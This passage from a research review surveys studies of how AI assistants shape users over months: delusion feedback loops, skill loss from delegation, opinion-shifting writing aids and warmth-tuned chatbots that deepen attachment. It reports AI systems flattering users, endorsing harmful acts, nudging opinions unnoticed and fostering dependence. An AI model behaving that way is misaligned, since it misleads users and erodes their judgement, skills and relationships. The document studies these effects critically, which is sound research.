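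*Cognitive drift* is a change in what she believes, how much evidence she wants and which explanations she still considers. *Behavioural drift* is a change in what she does, such as verifying fewer answers or acting on advice sooner. Drift can spread to people who do not use AI, for instance if her sister hears the new account of the husband often enough to accept it.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift can be beneficial and does not depend on false answers. Even an accurate reply can leave someone feeling that they understand more than they do. The account is conjectural, and testing it requires a baseline record of how people search, check and act before they have used an assistant for months. The paper also proposes simple routines for monitoring one's own thinking.

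In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that users and chatbots influence each other. They fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The model estimates how much a message endorsing a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so, and how quickly this effect fades. The model fitted the chats much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but halved within about half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user took 0.8 of a turn to halve.

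The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages, and this effect took 2.5 turns to halve. A chatbot may therefore sustain a false belief more by staying consistent with what it has already said than by agreeing with the user. None of the four formal models includes this effect. The study was not an experiment, so some other factor may have influenced both sides of the conversation.

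### Three routes to irreversibility

*Standards can shift.* In the conspiracy example, Bob would regain his old views if the AI stopped showing him the material. He stays converted because neither he nor the AI now has a reason to stop. To detect a shift in standards, a researcher could ask the woman to rate the same written account of a quarrel in January and again in December. If she judges the husband in it more harshly the second time, her standard has probably changed, since the account is the same. A control group would help show whether the assistant was responsible. Asking her again after some weeks without the assistant would show whether the change reverses.

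*Alternatives can weaken.* This is a form of path dependence, in which early choices make the same choice easier later and the alternatives costlier. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person's skill S and the share of tasks p that they hand to an AI of skill A, where S, p and A all run from 0 to 1:

dS/dt = S(1 − S)[(1 − p)(1 − S) − ΔpS]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

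In the first equation, practice builds skill and handing tasks to the AI erodes it, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, reliance grows at a speed set by κ whenever the AI performs better than the person. The only stable outcomes are full skill with no reliance, and no skill with full reliance. With the paper's default values (A = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), a person with a skill of 0.4 ends up with no skill if they start by handing over 30% of tasks, but fully skilled if they start at 10%. When the AI is more capable, more starting points lead to full reliance and no skill.

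If p stays fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it started, so the trap comes from people relying more on the AI as it outperforms them. Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate the model to real people, so it shows only that such a trap is possible. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) adds that escape may be hard because learning a skill requires already having some of it.

Friendships can weaken too. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people used to an AI that rarely shows anger or needs of its own may become less willing to tolerate disagreement and slow replies from other people. Friends may also stop calling, which the skill model does not cover.

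Testing people without AI would reveal a lost skill. *The enrichment paradox* cites endoscopists whose detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21% lower when AI was taken away after 12 weeks of use. To show that such a loss is hard to reverse, researchers would have to find that it persists after people resume practicing. For friendships, they could count the people a user could call about a problem, then see whether the number recovers when the user tries to get back in touch with friends.

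*Wanting can outlast liking.* Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the urge to seek it again. The woman might stop enjoying her nightly conversations and still feel driven to have them. Her judgement could be intact, and she might say that the habit does her no good. None of the four formal models represents wanting and liking separately. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems generally measure reward by engagement, such as clicks. But people can click out of an urge without enjoying what follows. Evidence of this split would be daily ratings of enjoyment that fall while the urge or the hours of use hold steady, a pattern researchers have looked for in trials lasting weeks. An urge that remained strong after a long break would suggest that the change is hard to reverse.

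### Other people and contrary experience

In the models by Chandra and colleagues and by Batista and Griffiths, the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence. The model by Qiu and colleagues has many users, but they communicate only through the AI. In real life, a husband can also provide evidence, by explaining why he went quiet or by behaving in a way that doesn't fit the theory.

Ghosh and colleagues include outside evidence in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. They track H, the logarithm of the odds a user gives to a false belief. In the simplest case, without outside evidence, it changes as follows:

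dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Here *a* is the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, and *r* measures the user's tendency to return to an even-handed view. If *a* is below 2*r*, a slight leaning fades. Above that threshold, the leaning grows until it sustains itself. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, belief settles at about 90% in whichever direction the user first leaned, even if that view is false. Weak contrary evidence then has little lasting effect, but strong enough evidence can move the user to the other view.

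Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, add a social network. In their simulations, a network of users stays stuck in a false belief when it has no informed members, and escapes when a few well-connected people learn the truth. The researchers assume that these people move steadily towards the truth and ignore pressure from others, so the escape partly follows from that assumption. Informed friends would also do little for a user who has stopped seeing them.

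Most of the models also focus on beliefs, which are only part of what can change. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot behaviour that encourages one-sided emotional bonds, treats sycophancy and attachment as separate. A chatbot can agree with an incorrect sum without encouraging attachment, or encourage more closeness than a user asked for without agreeing with anything. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that a focus on reinforced beliefs misses a deeper transformation it calls existential drift. For example, the woman could be right about everything her husband has done and still have come to prefer telling the assistant about it.

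## Experiments lasting one session: noticing the influence and working without the AI

In the models of sycophancy, a user who knew how the chatbot chose its replies could largely protect herself. To test whether real people have this understanding, researchers randomly assign them to use different versions of an AI for a few minutes, then compare the AI's measured effect on their judgement with what they think of the AI. Researchers can also take the AI away and measure how well people do without it.

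### Flattery that people take for fairness

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often chatbots side with their users. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts of three kinds. Among the replies that took a clear position, they counted those that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

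- On requests for general advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human respondents, who did so 39% of the time.
- On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- On descriptions of harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

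Overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because it matches the average of the other three figures. Developers have since released newer models, which may affirm users at a different rate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

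People who got the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.5 points in the real ones. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

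Participants showed little sign of noticing the flattery. They rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and readers do not easily notice omissions.

Knowing that the source was an AI did not protect participants either. In the second experiment, all the replies came from an AI, but the researchers told half of the 801 participants that a person had written them. People who thought they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but the replies still affected their sense of being right and their willingness to apologise, with no significant difference between the groups. However, someone who knows that an adviser is an AI doesn't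 necessarily know that it flatters people, which the informed user in the formal models did know.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Also, nobody established who had been at fault in the 800 real conflicts, and an AI that disapproves of its user could talk someone into apologising for a quarrel she did not cause. So the third experiment shows that a short chat can change how people judge their own conduct, but not that it made their judgement less accurate.

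### Text that people accept as their own

Another way to test whether people notice an AI's influence is to ask them to check a text meant to express their opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

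Writers changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most of those changes were light. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

The researchers then had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs without knowing which ones an AI had helped with. On 100-point scales, the same writers came across as 7.8 points more confident with AI help, 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 3.7 points less angry. Most writers disliked the idea of an AI making them look more extreme. The distortions shrank but did not disappear when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph.

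To test whether the writers simply didn't know that this could happen, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed some of them a disclaimer, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the disclaimer covered changes writers tend to dislike (such as more extreme opinions), changes they tend to welcome (such as clearer prose), or both. Among writers who saw no disclaimer, 57.8% strictly preferred the AI's text. None of the disclaimers reliably changed that share or how often writers edited.

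Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain the preference. The two remaining explanations are that writers knowingly accept some distortion in exchange for clearer prose, or that they believe the warning but think their own paragraph is an exception. Showing writers how strangers had rated both of their paragraphs might help distinguish between them, which a general statement about what AI "tends to" do cannot.

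The researchers also trained reward models to steer the AI away from changing a writer's stance. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the AI's text less often. Training a writing assistant on users' choices alone could therefore reward the kind of distortion that users say they object to.

These experiments measured how writers looked to other people, but a writer can sign a paragraph that overstates her views without adopting the stronger view. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, tested whether writers' own opinions change. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views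 on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position.

Participants mostly did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Even after people learned that the AI had been biased, their attitudes did not return to what they would otherwise have been.

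In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why such influence is hard to notice. They asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with an AI that argued for one side. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, the AI suggested text. The researchers then interviewed each writer while playing back a recording of the session.

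The suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they wanted to say. They read the AI's point and decided whether they agreed with it, instead of searching their memories for a point to make. They felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything. But a person can sincerely agree with every sentence in an essay whose subject came from the AI, and checking for agreement can't show them what they would have said without the suggestions.

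The team also analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Writers were more likely to cover a topic when the AI had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. This may partly be because writers influenced the suggestions, since the AI continued whatever they had already typed. The researchers also made the AI openly one-sided to make its influence easier to see, so an ordinary assistant may influence people less.

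The same could happen in a conversation about a marriage. Suppose the woman starts to describe a bad evening, and the assistant asks whether her husband often shows contempt for her. She may answer truthfully that he sometimes does, and never mention the worry about money that she had meant to raise.

### Influence measured against a right answer

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used tasks with known answers, so they could tell whether a change in someone's answer was a mistake. This is hard to tell with an opinion on the death penalty, which can't be checked against a known answer.

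1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers. It exaggerated the slight bias and answered "sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone, and after some practice showed no bias.
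4. They then did 300 more trials. In each one they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and could change their minds.

People gave an initial answer before they saw the model's. This initial answer was "sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials with the model and 61% in the last. They couldn't have been copying an answer they hadn't seen, so they must have absorbed the model's bias. Another group followed the same steps with answers from people instead of the model, and did not become more biased.

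The researchers then switched the labels, telling some participants that the AI's answers came from a person and others that a person's answers came from an AI. When the source disagreed with them, participants changed their answer at these rates:

| Who gave the answers | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| People | 32% | 11% |

Here the AI label made people more deferential, whereas in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues it made them less trusting but didn't weaken the influence. The tasks may explain the difference, because people may expect a computer to be better than they are at averaging 12 faces in half a second but not at judging a quarrel.

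In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. They worked with three algorithms in turn for 30 trials each. One was always accurate, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made large random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. These changes are small, but a separate group of 50 people who saw only the biased algorithm ended up about 5 points too high, and their bias grew as they went on.

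Glickman and Sharot also asked people how much each algorithm had influenced them. Participants reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one, although the researchers measured equal changes in judgement from both. Participants may still have felt some influence from the biased algorithm, but they underrated it compared with the accurate one. They may have been reporting how much each algorithm deserved to influence them. People who reason this way will be less aware of an algorithm's influence the more they would want to resist it.

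The researchers could detect the drift because they had counted the dots, but a person who talks to an assistant about her marriage has no comparable measure to check her judgments against.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

People who rely on an AI may lose the skill to check its answers. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), the human-AI interaction researcher Zana Buçinca points out that those who let an AI do the work from the start may never gain that skill.

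In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a brief session with an AI affects people's later work without it. In their first experiment, 354 people attempted 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their score.

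People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group, an effect size of 0.45. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% in the control group.

But this comparison was flawed because people in the AI group could use the AI to pass the screening test. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to leave out people who could not do fractions at all. The exclusions, including some for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group may therefore have kept weaker participants whom the researchers would have excluded from the control group.

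In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. They then excluded similar shares of each group, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems and removed it at the same point as the AI, so that both groups saw their screen change. A third experiment used reading-comprehension questions.

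| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

With the flaw fixed, the gap on fractions shrank from 17 points to 6, an effect size of 0.20. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. On the reading questions, both differences were significant. The 6-point gap is therefore the best estimate for fractions, and the evidence that people give up more easily after using AI is mixed.

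The second experiment also suggests that how people use the AI matters. Afterwards, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly got direct answers from it, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. On the final test, those who had mainly got direct answers solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had not used the AI solved 89%.

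Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison was not randomised. The groups had scored similarly on the pretest, but three easy fraction problems are a poor measure of patience or interest. Someone who wants to finish quickly may be more likely both to ask for answers and to skip hard problems later, whatever effect the AI has. To find out whether getting answers from the AI leads people to skip problems, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to an AI that gives only hints.

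It is also unclear whether the AI group lost anything. The control group spent the session practising and saw the correct solution after each mistake, so the AI group may only have missed that practice. Liu and colleagues say their findings suggest at least this.

The psychologist Sam Gilbert, whom Pillay also interviewed, distinguishes people's ability to do something from their incentive to do it. Gilbert argues that maps have made people less inclined to memorise routes but no less able to. Liu and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of this distinction. Correctly solving all the extra problems it skipped would have closed only about half the AI group's gap in each experiment. Unwillingness to try therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, although people may also have put less effort into the problems they attempted.

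Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from an AI make unaided work feel slower and harder than it used to, so people turn to the AI again. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not learn what they are capable of. If so, a woman who always uses an AI to work through her quarrels may have no idea how well she would handle one alone. The experiments did not test either idea.

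### Whether the AI comes early or late

If asking an AI first replaces a person's own thinking, people might do better to think first and ask later. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this with 393 people recruited online by researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto.

Each participant played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They had seven documents of varying reliability and had to write an essay explaining their decision.

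Some people had a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of the task, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Half of each group had 10 minutes, which felt rushed, and half had 30. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far to trust them, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts.

| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
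|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people were short of time, those who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it late, though not significantly higher than those who never had it. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but none of the differences between individual groups was significant. Pillay's article reports that early use worsened performance when people had enough time, which is a stronger claim than these tests support. There is better evidence that the benefit of extra time depended on when people had the chatbot. An extra 20 minutes added 3 to 4 points for people who started alone, but only about 1 point for those who started with the chatbot.

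Afterwards, participants wrote down the main idea of each document from memory. In the 30-minute groups, people who never had the chatbot recalled about three of the seven, and people who had it throughout recalled about two, a significant difference. The second group was also worse at judging which documents to trust, getting 34% right compared with 44%. People who remember less of the evidence and are worse at judging its reliability are less able to check an AI's interpretation of it.

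Participants also rated their own critical thinking. The ratings barely differed between the groups, regardless of when participants had used the chatbot, so they would not have revealed the differences that the researchers found in participants' essays and memories.

A clear advantage of late access was that, with 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, while making about as many arguments. Eight people in the late-access group had argued only against the company's offer, then added points in its favour after the chatbot listed them. An AI can therefore broaden people's thinking after they have formed their own view, provided that it presents the other side, which a sycophantic assistant might not do.

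This gives the woman another reason to write down her own view of a quarrel before she opens the assistant. But the political writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues had also written their own paragraphs first, and most still preferred the AI's. An earlier version helps only if the person goes back to it and takes it seriously.

### From minutes to months

Cheng and colleagues found that one eight-turn chat made people feel about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Repeated chats cannot keep adding a point each, so the effect must level off, fade between conversations or change in some other way. They measured the effect only once, straight after the chat, so we can't tell from their results which of these happens. Researchers have also followed users of sycophantic AI for three weeks, which is long enough to start telling these possibilities apart.

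Liu and colleagues likewise tested people immediately after removing the AI, and say they do not know whether the loss would last for hours or days. Someone who does badly on three fraction problems just after losing the AI might do well the next morning, or might use it again the next day, miss more practice and fall further behind. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people grew more biased with repetition, but 300 judgements of faces in one sitting cannot show at what point the bias stops growing, or whether it would last through a week without the model.

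Over months, people can also learn where an assistant is unreliable, stop asking it about certain subjects or switch to another. They can also drift into asking an assistant about everything. An experiment that assigns people a task and a chatbot takes away these choices, so it cannot show who would have kept using the chatbot, or for what.

A single session also doesn't show how other people respond over time. Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to apologise, not whether they apologised or how the other person reacted. If the woman doesn't apologise, her husband may apologise first or stop talking to her, and either reaction will affect what she tells the assistant the next night. An eight-turn chat is also too short for anyone to grow attached to an AI or lose the habit of ringing a sister.

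## Trials of growing attachment over days and weeks

To study how attachment forms, researchers need the same people to use the same AI many times. Bickmore and Picard did this for a month, well before today's chatbots. They found that deliberate relationship-building behaviour can affect how much people like and trust a computer agent and whether they want to continue, according to *Before Bringing It Up* (2026). In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this behaviour is needed to produce such effects, and whether people who keep wanting an AI also keep enjoying it.

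### Turning an AI's warmth up and down

A relationship-seeking AI simulates emotion, discloses things about itself and signals interest in a continuing bond. Researchers can instruct a model to behave this way, but a user may undo the instruction by asking it to stop. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations.

1. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce a reply.
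2. The researchers assembled thousands of pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it.
3. From these pairs, a training program found one list of numbers, the steering vector *v*. Adding it to the activations at a chosen layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.
4. During a conversation, the researchers added the vector at a strength they called λ:

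new activations = old activations + λ*v*

The trials used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at five settings of λ, from −1 (the coldest and most formal) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. In simulated tests at slightly stronger settings, asking the steered model to change its manner moved its score by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The same requests moved the scores of models given only written instructions by about 4 points.

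The vector also changed how much the model flattered people. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trials therefore can't fully separate the effect of warmth from the effect of being agreed with.

The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where commercial models fall on this scale. Relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28.

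In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were broadly representative of the population, and the British figure that a third of adults had used AI for emotional purposes comes from their opening survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a subject (their own wellbeing and relationships, or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last session, and dropout did not differ between versions. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and then, about a month later, answered more questions.

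### What changed, and when

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Average gap, in points | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
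| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | about +14 | No significant change after week one |
| Whether AI in general seems conscious | about +11 | Measured only at the end |

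The gap in engagement narrowed because people grew slightly tired of the relationship-seeking versions and slightly fonder of the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings of the former fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the latter rose by 0.19, so each moved by only three or four points over the month. A company that compared the two in a first conversation would have seen almost three times the advantage that remained by the twentieth. Critics of training on quick comparisons had argued that immediate approval is a poor guide to later approval, and here researchers measured the difference.

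Kirk and colleagues use "separation distress" to mean sadness at the end of the week's conversations. It rose by about two points a week on average, mostly in the final week. Participants were asked about a weekend's break in the first three weeks and a permanent ending in the fourth, so the late jump may reflect attachment that had already formed as well as new attachment. People who talk to an assistant every night have little occasion to find out how much they would miss it. Some of the sadness may also have been about the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they enjoyed, but that would not explain why the sadness was greater with the relationship-seeking versions.

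People in the trial felt less understood as the weeks passed, even as they grew sadder about stopping. Novelty also wears off in a good friendship, but the friends usually come to understand each other better.

Reliance, which covered wanting to consult the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, also varied with the subject of conversation. People who discussed their own lives scored 8.6 points higher, whereas relationship-seeking behaviour raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. A person who mostly talks to an assistant about her marriage could therefore come to rely on it even if its manner is fairly neutral.

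People's sense of the AI as a friend or a tool had settled by the first weekly survey. It may have formed as early as the first conversation, but people weren't asked until the end of the first week. Most still leaned towards "tool".

Beliefs about AI consciousness shifted only in the four-week trial. People who had used relationship-seeking versions said that AI seemed more conscious and rated it about 5 points more likely to actually be conscious, although most remained sceptical. In the one-conversation trial, these versions made no detectable difference a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the shift takes repeated exposure. However, the four-week group answered on the last day, shortly after talking to the AI, whereas the other group had gone a month without it. A single conversation might have shifted their beliefs too, but only for a few days. Questioning the four-week group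 again after a month's break would show whether their new beliefs lasted.

### The strongest pull came from moderate warmth

Engagement, likeability, attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future all peaked at moderately relationship-seeking settings, then levelled off or fell as the AI became more effusive. The median 2025 model, at 0.28, lay between the unsteered model and the moderate setting of 0.5, so a developer adjusting such a model for appeal would have had a reason to make it somewhat warmer. A user who is wary of effusive AIs may overlook a moderately warm one that she becomes more attached to.

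Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested whether participants would spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would be shut down. They could say goodbye or leave at once, for the same pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who left at once.

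In the one-conversation trial, only 28% said goodbye. This difference is weaker evidence than the comparisons between versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. People who signed up for a month of daily conversations and finished it may already have been fonder of talking to an AI.

People can also say goodbye for reasons other than attachment. Moderately relationship-seeking versions received the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also received many, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. The researchers suspect that some people said goodbye because they were curious how such a formal system would respond.

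### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines for each participant, because averages can't show whether liking fell and wanting rose in the same people. One line tracked liking, measured by daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and the other tracked wanting, measured by weekly separation distress. Both lines rose for nearly half of participants and fell for about a fifth. About an eighth came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence.

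The figure of 23% is not alarming in itself. If every line had sloped up or down at random, a quarter of people would have landed in this group. The evidence that the AI's behaviour matters comes from comparing the randomised versions, which the researchers did with a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm (NNH). It estimates how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to have a bad outcome than would have had it otherwise:

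NNH = 1 / (risk among exposed people − risk among the comparison group)

In an earlier draft of the paper, the NNH was 20 for relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding AI, meaning that the pattern was about 5 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking AI. The NNH was 28 for emotional versus political conversations. It was 12 for people who had both a relationship-seeking AI and emotional conversations compared with people who had neither, a difference of about 8 points. This combination is the closest to how people use a companion app, or how the woman with the strained marriage uses her assistant.

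The "harm" here is a pattern of ratings, not a diagnosis of dependence. The classification uses only the direction of each person's trend lines, so someone whose liking fell by one point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the AI. The trial also measured wanting with a single question, and the jump in the final week will have tilted many of those lines upwards. The trial gives good evidence that warmth and personal subjects make the pattern more common, but much weaker evidence that people who show it are becoming dependent.

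Other results also point to a gap between how appealing people find AI and how much they want it. People assigned relationship-seeking versions ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in the future. Participants who started with more loneliness and weaker social ties found the AI less engaging than others did, but were more inclined to seek AI companionship later. Heavy users of AI scored about 11 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, but were not detectably more sensitive to the combination of AI warmth and emotional topics.

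A user who wants to know whether this is happening to her has to ask both "Do I enjoy this as much as I did?" and "How would I feel if it stopped tonight?", because the answers can differ.

### No measurable gain in wellbeing

If people want something more and more because it does them good, that is less concerning. To test whether the AI did people good, Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. They combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. After a month, the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (uncertainty range −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). The trial was large enough that these results make even a small average effect of 0.2 standard deviations unlikely in either direction.

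People felt better right after talking to relationship-seeking AI than after talking to relationship-avoiding AI, by about 3 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. A user who judges an assistant by how she feels right after using it could easily mistake that lift for a lasting benefit.

The earlier draft also reported slightly worse emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations, among people assigned emotional subjects than among those assigned politics. Compared with the one-conversation trial, the politics group seemed to have improved while the emotional group had stayed the same, but that comparison has the same weakness as the one for goodbyes. Because everybody in both trials had talked to an AI at least once, researchers would need a group that did something else to learn whether talking to an AI is better.

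### Three weeks with a companion app or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so this result is weaker evidence against a small effect than the result from Kirk and colleagues.

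The groups did differ on one measure, a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, wanting support and wanting company. The Replika group scored about half a point higher after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe the scale as a desire to connect with others, but participants rated only what they wanted "right now". The chats may have made people more sociable, or left them feeling short of company.

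People who saw Replika as more human, crediting it with more feeling and awareness, were also much more likely to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But their scores on the separate social health questionnaire were no different from anyone else's. They may have noticed something the questionnaire missed, or they may have been rating how much they liked the chatbot. The researchers didn't assign people to see Replika as human, so they can't say whether this perception caused the reported effects.

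Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked who had carried on with their assigned activity. In the Replika group, 14 of 65 people had (22%), compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%). Only six people were still using Replika. These results don't necessarily contradict the growing wanting that Kirk and colleagues found, because the two trials measured different things. Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they were to stop using an AI they were about to lose, and what they intended to do later. Guingrich and Graziano asked what people had done when the app remained available. The trials also used different comparisons, and people can want an AI more than a colder AI even if it is less habit-forming than a word game.

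Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Mohit Chandra and colleagues in which people encouraged to use chatbots socially became more attached to them but not more dependent. Together, these results suggest that a few weeks of assigned use can produce attachment in a general sample, but that few people form a habit. They are less informative about people who choose an AI companion for themselves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes how some of these users grieved when a company altered their companion.

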